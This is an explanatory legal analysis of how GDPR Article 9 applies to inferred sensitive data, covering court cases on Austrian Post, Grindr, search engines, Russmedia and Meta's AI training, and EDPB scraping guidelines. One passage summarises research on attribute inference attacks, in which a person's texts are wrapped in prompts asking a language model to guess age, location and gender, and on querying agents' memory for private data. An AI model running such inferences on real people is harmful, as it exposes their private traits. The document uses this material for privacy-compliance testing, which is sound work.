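| Records in firms with under 1,000 staff (Omnibus IV) | Only for high-risk activities | Same rule, but large-scale processing always counts as high-risk |
| Use for a new purpose | Must be compatible, unless consent or a law covers it | Sensitivity counts against compatibility; the new purpose also needs an Article 9 exception |
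| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Contract, law or explicit consent | Explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest |
| Security | Measures that match the risk | Same rule, usually with a higher risk |
| Data breach | Notify the authority unless risk is unlikely; tell people if high risk is likely | Same rule, but high risk is more often likely |
| Maximum fine for processing without a legal ground | €20 million or 4% of turnover | The same |
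| Advertising based on profiling, on platforms | Allowed with a lawful basis, but not to minors | Banned, even with consent |
| Online political advertising based on profiling | Only with separate explicit consent and data from the person herself | Banned, even with consent |
| Sorting people by biometric data | AI Act does not ban sorting by age or sex | Banned for the traits in the AI Act's list, even with consent |

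### A fitness app before and after heart-rate logs

Suppose a company with 60 employees runs a fitness app with 200,000 users across the EU, who each pay €5 a month. Its turnover is €12 million a year. At first it shows the same training videos to everyone and stores only email addresses and payments.

These are ordinary personal data, and the contract with each user is a sufficient lawful basis. The company probably needs neither an impact assessment nor a data protection officer, since it does not monitor anyone. It must keep records because monthly billing is more than occasional, though Omnibus IV would end that duty. If someone stole the email addresses, the company would probably have to notify the authority because of the risk of fraudulent emails, but it might not have to notify every user.

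The company now lets users connect a watch that sends it their heart rate once a minute. That is 1,440 readings per user per day, or 288 million a day if everyone takes part. Under Recital 35, health data includes information on a person's "physiological or biomedical state", and months of readings can point to an irregular heartbeat or a pregnancy. The company should treat the logs as special category data from the first day, even though it plans to use them only for graphs.

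The company needs each user's explicit consent, and users who decline must be able to keep the videos they pay for. It must also finish an impact assessment before it switches the feature on. A single doctor with 2,000 patients does not process data on a large scale, but this company continuously measures a hundred times as many people. The assessment should cover whether the server needs every reading. If the phone calculated a daily average and sent only that, the company would receive at most 200,000 figures a day and could still show users how their fitness is changing.

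Heart-rate tracking is part of what the company sells, so the company must appoint a data protection officer. It must keep records of the feature under both the current rule and Omnibus IV, though under Omnibus IV it could leave out billing.

The marketing department may then suggest passing the logs to an insurer that offers discounts to healthy users. This purpose is very different from drawing graphs, so the company needs separate explicit consent. If the insurer's software sets the price without human involvement, the user must also have explicitly consented to that decision and be able to have a person review it. Emailing users about the company's own new training plan would be much easier to justify, as long as the company does not choose the recipients by their heart rate.

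Suppose the app also has a public feed where users post their runs. If the feed is more than a minor feature, the company is an online platform, and with 60 employees it is too big for the small-firm exemption in the Digital Services Act. It may show all users an advertisement for running shoes, but it may not show one for blood pressure monitors only to users with a high resting pulse, even with their consent.

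If a thief copies the logs, the company will almost certainly have to tell every user who connected a watch, unless it encrypted the data and kept the key somewhere else. The maximum fine for processing the logs without valid consent is €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, 4 per cent is only €480,000, so the maximum is €20 million, which is more than it earns in a year. The maximum would be the same if the company had misused only the email addresses. The authority must keep the fine proportionate, so the real amount would be much lower.

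## Testing a system that infers facts about people

A retailer that never asks customers about their health can still end up with a list of those who are probably ill, because software can often infer this from their purchases. Lawyers call facts derived this way inferred data. Whether inferred data falls under Article 9 of the GDPR depends on the comparison-or-deduction test, which a controller can apply only if it knows what its system can deduce.

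### How a model recovers a deleted fact

Suppose a lender deletes the "ethnic origin" column from its customer file before training a model to predict who will repay a loan. The file still contains postcodes and first names, which often differ between ethnic groups. An ordinary attribute that correlates with a sensitive one is called a proxy.

A few proxies together can be almost as good as the deleted column. For example, a minority might make up 10 per cent of a city's population but 60 per cent of one district's. A customer's address in that district then raises the probability that she belongs to the minority from 10 to 60 per cent. If 20 per cent of the minority and 1 per cent of everyone else share her first name, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, from 1.5 to 1 to 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent. This assumes that, within each group, the name is as common in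 the district as elsewhere. Real proxies overlap, so the gain is usually smaller.

The model can infer ethnic origin without being designed to. If the lender's staff used to refuse loans to the minority and the lender trains the model on their old decisions, any combination of fields that predicts a refusal improves the model's results. The model then uses district and name in place of the missing ethnic origin column.

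Other systems have no obvious proxy to remove. Many compress each customer's history into a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, called a representation or embedding, and training adjusts the numbers until they predict something useful, such as the next purchase. If people with coeliac disease shop differently from other people, numbers that predict shopping well will also differ between the two groups. Engineers can check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the illness from the numbers alone. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the information is still there, spread across many numbers.

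Deleting the column that contains a sensitive fact is worth doing, because staff can no longer look the fact up and a thief can't simply read it. But someone may still be able to infer the fact from the remaining data, and the Court of Justice considers what can be inferred as well as what is recorded explicitly.

A system's representations do not all automatically become special category data because a probe can infer a sensitive trait from them. The Court of Justice has never ruled on such representations, and if even a very weak statistical link to a sensitive trait were enough, almost every purchase history would be special category data. It matters how much the representations reveal about a person and who could extract that information.

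### What researchers have measured

By 2026 researchers treated it as established that language models can guess personal attributes from what people write, and were studying the consequences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to such guesses, notes that models can infer sensitive attributes from text and images, and that this leakage of personal information can build up over repeated conversations.

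*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that needs little skill. The attacker uses an already trained model, without retraining it, and places a person's texts between two pieces of instruction that ask for attributes such as age, location and gender. The model returns a list of guesses. Researchers measure success by comparing the guesses with the true values across all people and attributes.

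*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) extends the attack from conversations to the structured decisions that an AI system called Jev produces. It also cites work in which researchers recovered private information from the memory of AI agents just by querying them.

*Beyond PII* (2025) reports a survey in which 240 people in the United States judged what a model could infer from short texts. They did only slightly better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. This weakens the argument that users who reveal a sensitive fact indirectly have chosen to do so.

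*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic tests of how well language models infer facts about people from what they write. The researchers collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and had people label eight attributes, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the right value as its first guess in about 85 per cent of cases and among its top three guesses in about 95 per cent. The researchers estimated that this cost a hundredth as much as using human investigators. Removing direct clues with a commercial anonymisation tool reduced the accuracy but did not stop the inference.

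None of the eight attributes is on the Article 9 list, although place of birth comes close to ethnic origin. The 85 per cent result is therefore little direct evidence of how well a system infers health or religion. *Beyond PII* also points out that few real-world datasets exist for such research. This is unsurprising, since a dataset would have to pair people's own texts with accurate information about them.

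For the listed categories, an older study is more informative. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers without using any personal attribute, then fitted a simple statistical model, in effect a probe, to predict each attribute from those numbers.

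"Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior" (2013) tested a model that inferred personal attributes from Facebook Likes. It measured how often the model could tell apart two random people, one with the attribute and one without, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The model scored 95 per cent for African Americans and white Americans, 88 per cent for gay and straight men, 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans, 82 per cent for Christians and Muslims, and 75 per cent for lesbian and straight women. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly relied on Likes for subjects such as music and television programmes. Testing on such pairs makes the task look easier than it is in a whole population, where most people lack the attribute and the model would produce many false positives.

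Five years later, *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018), by José González Cabañas, Ángel Cuevas and Rubén Cuevas, showed that Facebook was already attaching such labels to people on a large scale. The researchers used a browser extension to collect about 126,000 different advertising interests that Facebook had assigned to several thousand users. With the help of human raters, they identified roughly 2,000 that related to health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. They then used Facebook's advertising tool to check how many people an advertiser could reach through these interests, and found that up to 73 per cent of Facebook's users in the EU had been assigned at least one.

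*Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019) found that Facebook had labelled almost the same share of its EU users with potentially sensitive interests nine months after the GDPR took effect as five months before.

Facebook replied at the time that an interest in a gay pride event is not a statement about anyone's sexual orientation. This is a fair point about accuracy, because the study counted labels without checking whether they were true. But it has been a much weaker defence since the *Meta* ruling, under which an inference need not be correct to be covered by the special category rules.

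### Austrian Post's party scores

Austrian Post, the national postal company, also sold address data to advertisers. From 2017 it estimated how receptive people across Austria were to election advertising from each of five parties. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of the country's highest administrative court, describes the method. Polling firms asked people anonymously about their interest in such advertising and about their age, education, income and place of residence. The company used these characteristics to define marketing groups. It calculated how likely each group was to be interested in each party from the surveys and regional election results. It then gave named people the values of their group, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", without asking for their consent.

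An estimate about a named person is information about that person, whether or not it is correct. Austrian Post argued that the scores described anonymous groups and so were not personal data. If they were, it said, nobody could publish election results, because those also let readers place a neighbour in a group of voters. The judges replied that an election analysis assigns no value to any individual, whereas the company had assigned one to each named person.

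The company's second argument was that data can "reveal" a political opinion only if it comes from the person herself, and these values came from statistics. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected this, adopting the reasoning of Austria's Supreme Court in an April 2021 case brought by a man whom the company had marked as a target for advertising by the FPÖ, a right-wing party. Article 9 is meant to protect people from discrimination, which they can suffer for opinions that others merely attribute to them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof added that indirect hints are enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise a political attitude in them, and that rejection of a party and indifference both count as political attitudes.

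The courts also accepted that information does not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from it about a person's politics. The Supreme Court stressed that its case was about the finished scores. It left open whether a company already breaches Article 9 when it uses harmless facts, such as address and sex, to estimate someone's politics.

The administrative judges considered the law so clear that they did not refer the case to the Court of Justice. Less than eight months later, that court took the same view of indirect disclosure in the Lithuanian case on spouses' names.

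The Austrian data protection authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019 for the party estimates and for using data on parcel deliveries and changes of address in marketing, according to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data*. A lower court discontinued the proceedings, had to reopen them after the authority appealed, and set the fine at €16 million in December 2024. In June 2026 the highest administrative court reduced it to €13 million and confirmed that the party estimates, which covered about 2.2 million people, were special category data, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*.

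The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's official headnote *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026) records that Austrian Post's data protection manager and data protection officer had reviewed the scores beforehand with the departments concerned. They wrongly concluded that the scores were not personal data, so they never considered whether Article 9 applied. The court still found gross negligence, but counted the review in the company's favour when it set the fine.

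Political parties that use such profiles also run a risk. In October 2026 the German news report *Behörde* (2026) described how a data protection authority had reprimanded four parties for election advertising based on user profiles. The complaints went back to 2021, when a browser extension showed which advertisements people were receiving.

### Grindr and the name of an app

The Norwegian case against Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people, involved no scores. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR under the European Economic Area agreement. According to the Oslo District Court (2024), a January 2020 technical report for the Norwegian Consumer Council found that the app shared users' IP addresses, GPS locations, ages and genders with a very large number of other companies. The companies also received an identifier for the app, so they knew that each person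 used Grindr.

Norway's data protection authority considered that a person's use of Grindr "strongly indicates that they belong to a sexual minority" (quoted in ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*). It first planned to fine Grindr 100 million kroner, but in December 2021 it imposed 65 million, partly because Grindr had cooperated and improved the way it asked for consent.

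The Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine against Grindr in September 2023, and Grindr has lost twice in court since. In July 2024 the district court held that the fact of being a registered user is in itself information about a person's sexual relationships or sexual orientation, according to heise online's *Data protection*. On 21 October 2025 the Borgarting Court of Appeal agreed that passing on the app identifier disclosed special category data. The judges also found the users' consent invalid because Grindr had made it a condition of using the service, which left users no real choice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*. Grindr then had one month to ask for permission to appeal to Norway's Supreme Court, according to GRC Report's *Norwegian Court Upholds Fine Against Adult Dating App Over Data Privacy Violations*.

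Article 9 covers data "concerning" sexual orientation, including data that do not identify the exact orientation and data that lead to mistaken conclusions. It therefore helps the company little that some people with a Grindr account are straight and curious, or that an account does not show whether a man is gay or bisexual. Heise mentions an American organisation that wanted to use Grindr data to report gay priests to the Catholic Church, which would get a priest on the list into trouble whatever his precise orientation.

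The identifier could also reach companies beyond Grindr's own partners. One of those partners, the advertising service MoPub, had 160 partners of its own, and one of these reserved the right to pass information on to 4,000 more, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations*. An audit of only Grindr's predictive models would have missed this data sharing.

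### A model that flags 65,000 customers

A retailer has one million customers, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people, have a particular chronic illness. It builds a model to identify them from their purchases. The model correctly flags 80 per cent of customers with the illness and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without it.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
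| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The retailer has flagged 65,000 people, of whom only 16,000, about 25 per cent, are ill. Healthy customers outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among the healthy produces many false alarms.

The 49,000 wrong flags are health data, as are the 16,000 correct ones. The Court of Justice held in *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* that an inference counts even if it is wrong. The retailer could not treat the two groups differently in practice anyway, because it would have to ask all 65,000 people for their diagnoses to find out which flags were correct.

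The retailer's better argument is that none of the flags are health data. Three out of four are wrong, so a flag does not show that a customer is ill, just as the name of a banned substance is generally not enough to draw conclusions about an athlete's health. The Court has not settled how probable an inference must be for Article 9 to apply, or whether the article covers statistical scores.

Even so, this argument will probably fail. Readers of the athlete's notice and the pharmacy order had to make the deduction themselves, but here the retailer has made it and stored the result next to a name. Like the supermarket's "probably coeliac" tag, the flag is an explicit statement about health. The Austrian courts treated party scores the same way, although the scores came from group averages and no one had tested them against any individual's real opinion. All 65,000 flags are therefore health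 data.

The other 935,000 customers also have a value in this column. An empty flag lowers the probability of illness from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and information about good health is also information about health. The Austrian judges held that the particular value in a party score is irrelevant, because the type of data determines whether it belongs to a special category. By the same reasoning, the column is health data for all one million customers.

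The retailer therefore needs explicit consent from everyone whose purchases it will put through the model before running it, not just from the 65,000 people the model flags. Renaming the column "segment B" would not change this, because the retailer would still know what the segment means.

### A test procedure

The example is easy because the retailer set out to find ill people. Most systems have another purpose, so their owners must check whether the outputs reveal anything on the list. A workable check has five steps.

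1. List the outputs. This means everything the system produces or passes on about a person, including scores, segments, recommendations, representations and the notes that a chatbot keeps about its users. Identifiers that go to partners belong on the list, as the Grindr case shows. Fields that nobody looks at belong there too.

2. Test whether each output predicts a listed attribute. For this the controller needs some people whose true attributes it knows, and their answers are themselves special category data. Asking volunteers for explicit consent is usually the cleanest route. (Special rules for bias testing may offer another.) If the system is a language model, the tester can use the attacker's method, asking it to guess the volunteers' attributes from their texts and comparing its guesses with their answers.

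3. Compare the result with the base rate, meaning the share of people in the whole population who have the attribute. Overall accuracy is misleading here. The retailer's model is right about 947,000 customers out of a million, or 94.7 per cent, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent. The useful comparison is between the 25 per cent who are ill among those flagged and the 2 per cent who are ill among all customers. The flag makes illness about twelve times as likely.

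4. Check who receives each output, what they can combine it with and what they do with it. Under the Court's test a harmless purpose does not make revealing data ordinary. A purpose can still make weak data worse, for instance if staff start to treat a vague segment as a sign of illness.

5. Record the decision with its date, the version of the system, the test results, the reasons and the name of the person responsible. Retraining the model, adding a data source or finding a new recipient should trigger a new test.

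A small sample can give misleading results when few people have the illness. Among 1,000 volunteers, only about 20 would have it, and a model that actually detects 80 per cent of cases could appear to detect anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. With 10,000 volunteers, about 200 would have it, and the margin of error would shrink to about five or six points either way. Volunteers may also differ from other customers, since people who are ill may be more or less willing to take part in a health study.

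Suppose the retailer finds 10,000 volunteers and tests its illness flag along with two outputs it built for other reasons. One is a segment called "home cooking", and the other is the 5 per cent of customers who score highest for being likely to leave.

| Output | People | Ill | Share who are ill | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness flag | 650 | 160 | 25% | Offers of special food |
| "Home cooking" segment | 500 | 45 | 9% | Recipe emails |
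| Highest scores for "likely to leave" | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | Discount vouchers |

Among any 500 volunteers, we would expect about 10 to be ill, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. The retailer therefore learns nothing about this illness from the score for customers likely to leave, so the score is ordinary data as far as health is concerned. The retailer still has to test it for the other listed attributes.

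The cooking segment is the hardest to classify. Its members are four and a half times as likely to be ill as customers in general, which cannot be chance, but 91 per cent of them are not ill, so nobody would conclude that a customer was ill just because she was in the segment. It's probably the kind of vague conclusion that the Austrian courts left outside Article 9, as long as the retailer uses it only for recipes. The retailer could reduce the risk by finding out which products account for the connection, removing them and testing again. It should not give the segment to an insurer, which could combine it with claims data and reach a much firmer conclusion.

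No court has set a figure above which an output becomes sensitive. A controller has to judge each case by how firm a conclusion the output supports, and testing gives it some basis for doing so. Testing also makes it harder for an authority to accuse the controller of not having checked.

Not having tested a system is a poor defence when the data plainly allow the conclusion, because the Court does not consider what a controller wanted to know. Some lawyers might still advise against testing, since it would show someone at the retailer that home cooks were more often ill, which nobody there knew before. But Austrian Post was fined for gross negligence after its review omitted a necessary question.

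### Two opposite mistakes

Checking only column names is a common mistake. A search for fields called "religion" or "diagnosis" finds the sensitive data that someone entered deliberately but misses the rest. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example from online advertising. When a web page offers advertising space, it sends out a request that may include a code for the page's subject. In one widely used list of codes, IAB7-3 stands for HIV and AIDS and IAB7-18 for depression. Every advertising company has the list, but neither the field nor the code looks sensitive to someone without it.

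A check of column names can also miss sensitive data in payment records, since a table called "transactions" would pass. In November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, found that the contents of a shopping cart may be sensitive data, as Rijo reports.

It is a mistake to treat all personal data as sensitive because a sufficiently capable model could infer something from any of it. A company that takes this view has to ask for explicit consent to keep a delivery address. Customers who see such requests everywhere will click through them, including the few that matter. The company may also give postcodes and medical files the same care, which usually means less care for the medical files. The law does not require this approach, since even the strict Austrian rulings exclude data that allow only vague conclusions.

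A delivery address is ordinary data in almost every customer file, but not when the company uses it to estimate which customers are Muslim or when it is the address of a hospice.

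## Handling sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Some organisations collect sensitive data without asking for them. A search engine indexes an article about a mayor's cancer because it indexes the whole newspaper. A classified-ads site publishes what its users type, which can include sensitive data. A company that scrapes (copies) millions of web pages to train a language model collects patients' blogs along with recipes and football reports.

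Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for sensitive data collected by accident. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies even if the controller was not trying to learn the sensitive fact, and that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the data was collected in one block. Taken literally, this would forbid web search, since no search engine can ask everyone named on the internet for explicit consent. The Court had already kept search engines lawful in 2019 by deciding when the ban starts to apply to them, without adding an exception.

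### A search engine acts on request

Four people in France asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names. GC had stood in a local election, and her link led to a satirical montage about an intimate relationship with the mayor she worked for. AF was a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology who appeared in a newspaper article about a member's suicide. BH appeared in old articles about an investigation into party funding, although the proceedings against him had ended with his discharge in 2010. ED had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexually assaulting children.

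Google refused all four requests, and the French data protection authority closed the resulting complaints. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then asked the Court of Justice whether the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine.

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually known as *GC and Others*, the CJEU rejected Google's argument that it should be exempt from the ban on processing special categories of data. The Court reasoned that the wording of the ban covers every controller (paragraph 42), that no provision contains a general derogation for search engines (paragraph 43), and that leaving them out would defeat the purpose of protecting such data more strongly (paragraph 44). The case arose under the 1995 Directive, but the Court also took the GDPR into account.

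The Court then limited what the ban requires. Every controller must comply "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities" (paragraph 37). A search engine is responsible for referring people to someone else's page, above all by showing the link to anyone who searches for a person's name, but not for the sensitive data on that page (paragraph 46). The ban therefore applies to it only through a check it carries out at the request of the person concerned, under the supervision of the national authorities (paragraph 47).

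Google can thus index an article about someone's illness without first finding an exception. Once that person asks it to remove the link, it must in principle do so unless an exception applies (operative part of the judgment, FRA, *CJEU Case C-136/17*). For example, it may keep the link if the person manifestly made the data public, or if showing the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. The article itself stays online even if Google removes the link.

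A search engine stores and organises sensitive data long before anyone complains, and Article 9 bans storage as well as display. In its judgment, the Court named no exception for this earlier period, but treated the ban as requiring nothing from the operator until a request arrives.

### A marketplace acts before publication

On 1 August 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and the first court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then ruled for Russmedia because it considered the company a mere host, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025).

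In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the operator of a site that publishes users' advertisements must, before they go online, identify those that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data are about. If not, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. EU law protects hosts from liability for their users' content in some situations, but the operator cannot use that protection to escape its duties under the GDPR.

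Russmedia had these duties because it was a joint controller with the advertiser. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarises the reasons. Russmedia's terms let it use, distribute, modify and pass on advertisements without giving a reason, so it was publishing them partly for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how long they ran and under which headings, and it let people post anonymously. An operator that knows, or ought to know, that users are liable to post sensitive data must therefore plan for this when it designs the service.

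The ruling can reduce the privacy of people who advertise honestly. The Court accepted that a man who mentions he is gay in an advertisement for a flatmate can give explicit consent simply by placing the advertisement himself. But the site can only know that he wrote it if it collects his identity, so it ends up holding his name beside a fact he might have preferred to post anonymously. The Court also held that these duties do not amount to a general obligation to monitor content, which EU law forbids, but it is hard to see how a site could find the few sensitive advertisements without examining all of them.

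Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, notes that some commentators say the ruling reshapes the duties of online operators, while others question whether its points apply elsewhere. A social network also publishes what users write and reserves broad rights in its terms, but it could still argue for lighter checks, because the Court asks whether the measures are appropriate in the particular circumstances, including the risk.

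### Why the two results differ

Google and Russmedia were both controllers under the same ban, but they contributed to the harm in different ways. The public could read the false advertisement only because Russmedia published it, whereas newspapers had already published the articles about BH and Google made them easier to find. A marketplace also receives each advertisement from one person through its own form and can check it before publishing it, while a search engine has no contact with the people who write web pages or the people they write about.

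It also matters whether acting later helps. If Google removes a link from the results for someone's name, it undoes most of what it added, but when Russmedia deleted the advertisement, the copies stayed online.

These differences don't fully explain the gap. In *GC and Others* the Court said that search engines play a decisive role in spreading personal data and can give users a more or less detailed profile of someone (paragraph 36). A damaging search result may also affect a person for years before they discover it. A more likely explanation is that a duty to check every page in advance would end general web search, while a classified-ads site can keep operating under one. The Court didn't give this reason, but the words "powers and capabilities" are compatible with it.

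### Meta's training data in the Cologne court

A company that trains an AI model on web pages collects what others have published, as a search engine does, but unlike a search engine it builds a product out of the text itself. The EDPB first gave a general view of AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. It expressly excluded special categories from its analysis and only restated the ban on processing them, the rule on mixed datasets and the requirement that people intended to make their data public.

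In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, including comments and photographs. The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused that May. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis under Article 6, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

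The judges ruled against the consumer centre but agreed with it on several points about Article 9. They thought it certain that the training data would contain sensitive data, given the Court of Justice's broad test, and they applied the rule on mixed datasets. They also accepted that Meta's lack of interest in anyone's health or religion was no defence.

The Cologne judges nevertheless found that the ban did not prevent the training. For what users post about themselves, they relied on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. They reasoned that an average user must know that anyone can read a public post and that search engines can find it, as Heise's *Cologne ruling* reports. This reading is generous because the Court of Justice requires an explicit choice to reach the general public, and the judges inferred that choice from the public setting.

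The exception does not cover posts about other people. A woman who writes about her brother's depression cannot waive his protection. Relying on *GC and Others*, the judges reasoned that if the company is not targeting sensitive data, the ban on processing his data needs "activation" by a request from him to remove it from the post or the training set.

They gave several reasons for extending a ruling on search engines in this way:

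- The *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* cases concerned personalised advertising and medicine orders, which they considered too different from AI training to settle the matter.
- In the AI Act the EU set itself the aim of leading in trustworthy AI, and its recitals acknowledge that generative models need vast amounts of text and images. A literal reading of Article 9 would make such training impossible.
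- The AI Act regulates the deliberate use of sensitive data in some high-risk systems but not their accidental use in training. The judges concluded that the legislature saw no need for a rule because it did not regard such training as unlawful.

The inference from silence is the weakest of these. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, as the judges noted, so the legislature may just as well have assumed that the ban would still apply. The "activation" rule also gives the brother little protection. He may never learn of his sister's post, Meta's objection form helps him only if she uses it, and the judges accepted that Meta can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

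Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to Heise. Valentino Halim, a lawyer who welcomed it, thought it was unclear whether the Court of Justice would support such a narrow view of the ban. The Cologne court could not refer the question in urgent proceedings and said it would consider doing so in a full trial.

No full trial seems to have followed. Christine Steffen, the consumer centre's legal counsel, told Computer Weekly that the centre was still considering whether to continue. PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* covers another German case about the same training. It reports a remark by the court there that the training violates Article 9, particularly for people without an account who appear in other users' public posts, comments and images. If that view prevailed, Meta would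 have no defence for using the data of the group that the Cologne judges protected least.

### The EDPB's conditions for AI developers

On 7 July 2026 the data protection authorities set out a common position in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public consultation. It covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI or reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. These organisations need a lawful basis under Article 6 in any event, and the Board expects most to rely on legitimate interests.

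The Board considers that *GC and Others* can be relevant to the "incidental and residual" collection of special category data. By this it means processing that the controller does not intend but that will happen to some extent even though it has taken measures to prevent it. The controller must analyse its own case and meet four conditions (paragraph 73):

- (a) its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
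- (b) it processes special category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose;
- (c) it is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the processing includes such data, and so to prevent their collection;
- (d) the controller takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the spread of such data.

The requirement that collection be unintentional rules out some projects. A company that scrapes a diabetes forum so that its chatbot understands diabetics is collecting health data on purpose and needs an exception. It is much less clear what makes a project similar to a search engine, because the Board does not say which features count. A general crawl resembles web search in that it follows links automatically and does not pick out individuals. A crawl of a few hundred selected sites resembles it less, although sensitive data is easier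 to keep out of it.

The measures that the Board lists as a minimum (paragraph 74) run through the whole life of the model.

Before collection, the developer defines precise criteria and applies filters to keep out special category data. It also excludes types of website that are bound to contain problematic material, such as social networks used mainly by minors.

After collection, the controller deletes any sensitive data that got through, either immediately or as soon as it identifies them. A person requesting deletion need only give a plausible indication that the data fall under Article 9.

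During development, the developer must make it hard to extract such data from the model, test the model, and show state-of-the-art resistance to privacy attacks, which try to get a model to reveal what was in its training data. Output filters must stop the finished system from giving users information that reveals special category data.

**After development**, whoever uses the model in an AI system monitors what it produces. If special category data still appear, they must act immediately, for example by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts. The Board suggests considering "unlearning" in the longer term, meaning methods that remove particular data from a trained model.

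The developer must be able to prove that it meets the conditions and that its measures work, and it must regularly re-check those measures against the state of the art (paragraphs 75 to 77). This is far more than the Court demanded of Google in *GC and Others*. The Board borrows the reasoning of that case, but the duty to act in advance is closer to *Russmedia*.

| | Search engine | Online marketplace | AI developer (draft guidelines) |
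|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Pages that others have published | Advertisements that users submit | Pages that others have published |
| When the duty begins | When the person asks | Before publication | Before collection |
| Main duty | Check the request and usually remove the link | Find sensitive advertisements, verify the advertiser, refuse if necessary | Filter, delete, test the model and monitor its output |
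| Effect of acting later | Removes the link from searches for the name | Does not reach copies on other sites | Cleans the dataset but not easily the trained model |

### Whether an exception is still necessary

Law firms disagree about what the draft means for developers who meet these conditions. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* advises that special category data need an Article 9(2) condition even for incidental or residual processing. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reads the draft as requiring a condition for intentional processing, but not as making residual processing necessarily unlawful without one. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* also concludes that incidental collection is not automatically unlawful if the developer has safeguards before, during and after training.

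Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) has elements of both readings. It reports that a developer that cannot technically prevent collection needs an exception, then describes the framework based on *GC and Others* as a nuance.

The draft's wording favours Slaughter and May's reading. Paragraph 67 requires an exception for "the intended scraping" of special category data. Paragraph 69 says that collecting such data despite precautions is unlawful if nothing in data protection law justifies it, but this is subject to the paragraphs that follow. Paragraph 74 provides that, where the conditions are met, the ban applies to the controller "only within this framework" of responsibilities, powers and capabilities. That sentence would have no effect if every unintended item needed an exception.

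The confusion probably comes from the executive summary, where the Board requires an exception for scraping that involves special category data but omits the word "intended". The Board turns to *GC and Others* in the next sentence, so the summary does not contradict the body, but a reader who stops before that sentence will take away the stricter rule.

So a developer that meets all four conditions does not need an exception for sensitive data that it has not noticed. Once it identifies a page with such data, keeping the page is a choice, so it must delete the page or find an exception. The ordinary rule applies to a developer that fails any of the conditions. But the Board warns in paragraph 72 against treating the judgment as a general exemption, and nowhere states outright that no exception is necessary, so a developer should not assume that it can do without one for unnoticed data.

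The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. On 17 November the EDPB's page had only version 1.0, so developers are working with a draft that the Board may still change.

### Too lenient or too demanding

People whose data end up in training sets can object that the Board has created an exception that the GDPR lacks. The GDPR's list of exceptions is closed, the Court interprets it strictly, and in *GC and Others* the Court denied that there is a general derogation. The Court also based the search engine's lighter duty on the fact that it adds only a link, which it can remove. A developer copies the whole text, and the Board acknowledges that personal data are hard to delete from a model after training, so a developer that breached Article 9 might be unable to undo the breach. The Commission's proposal to add an exception for AI development also suggests doubt about whether the present law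 allows one.

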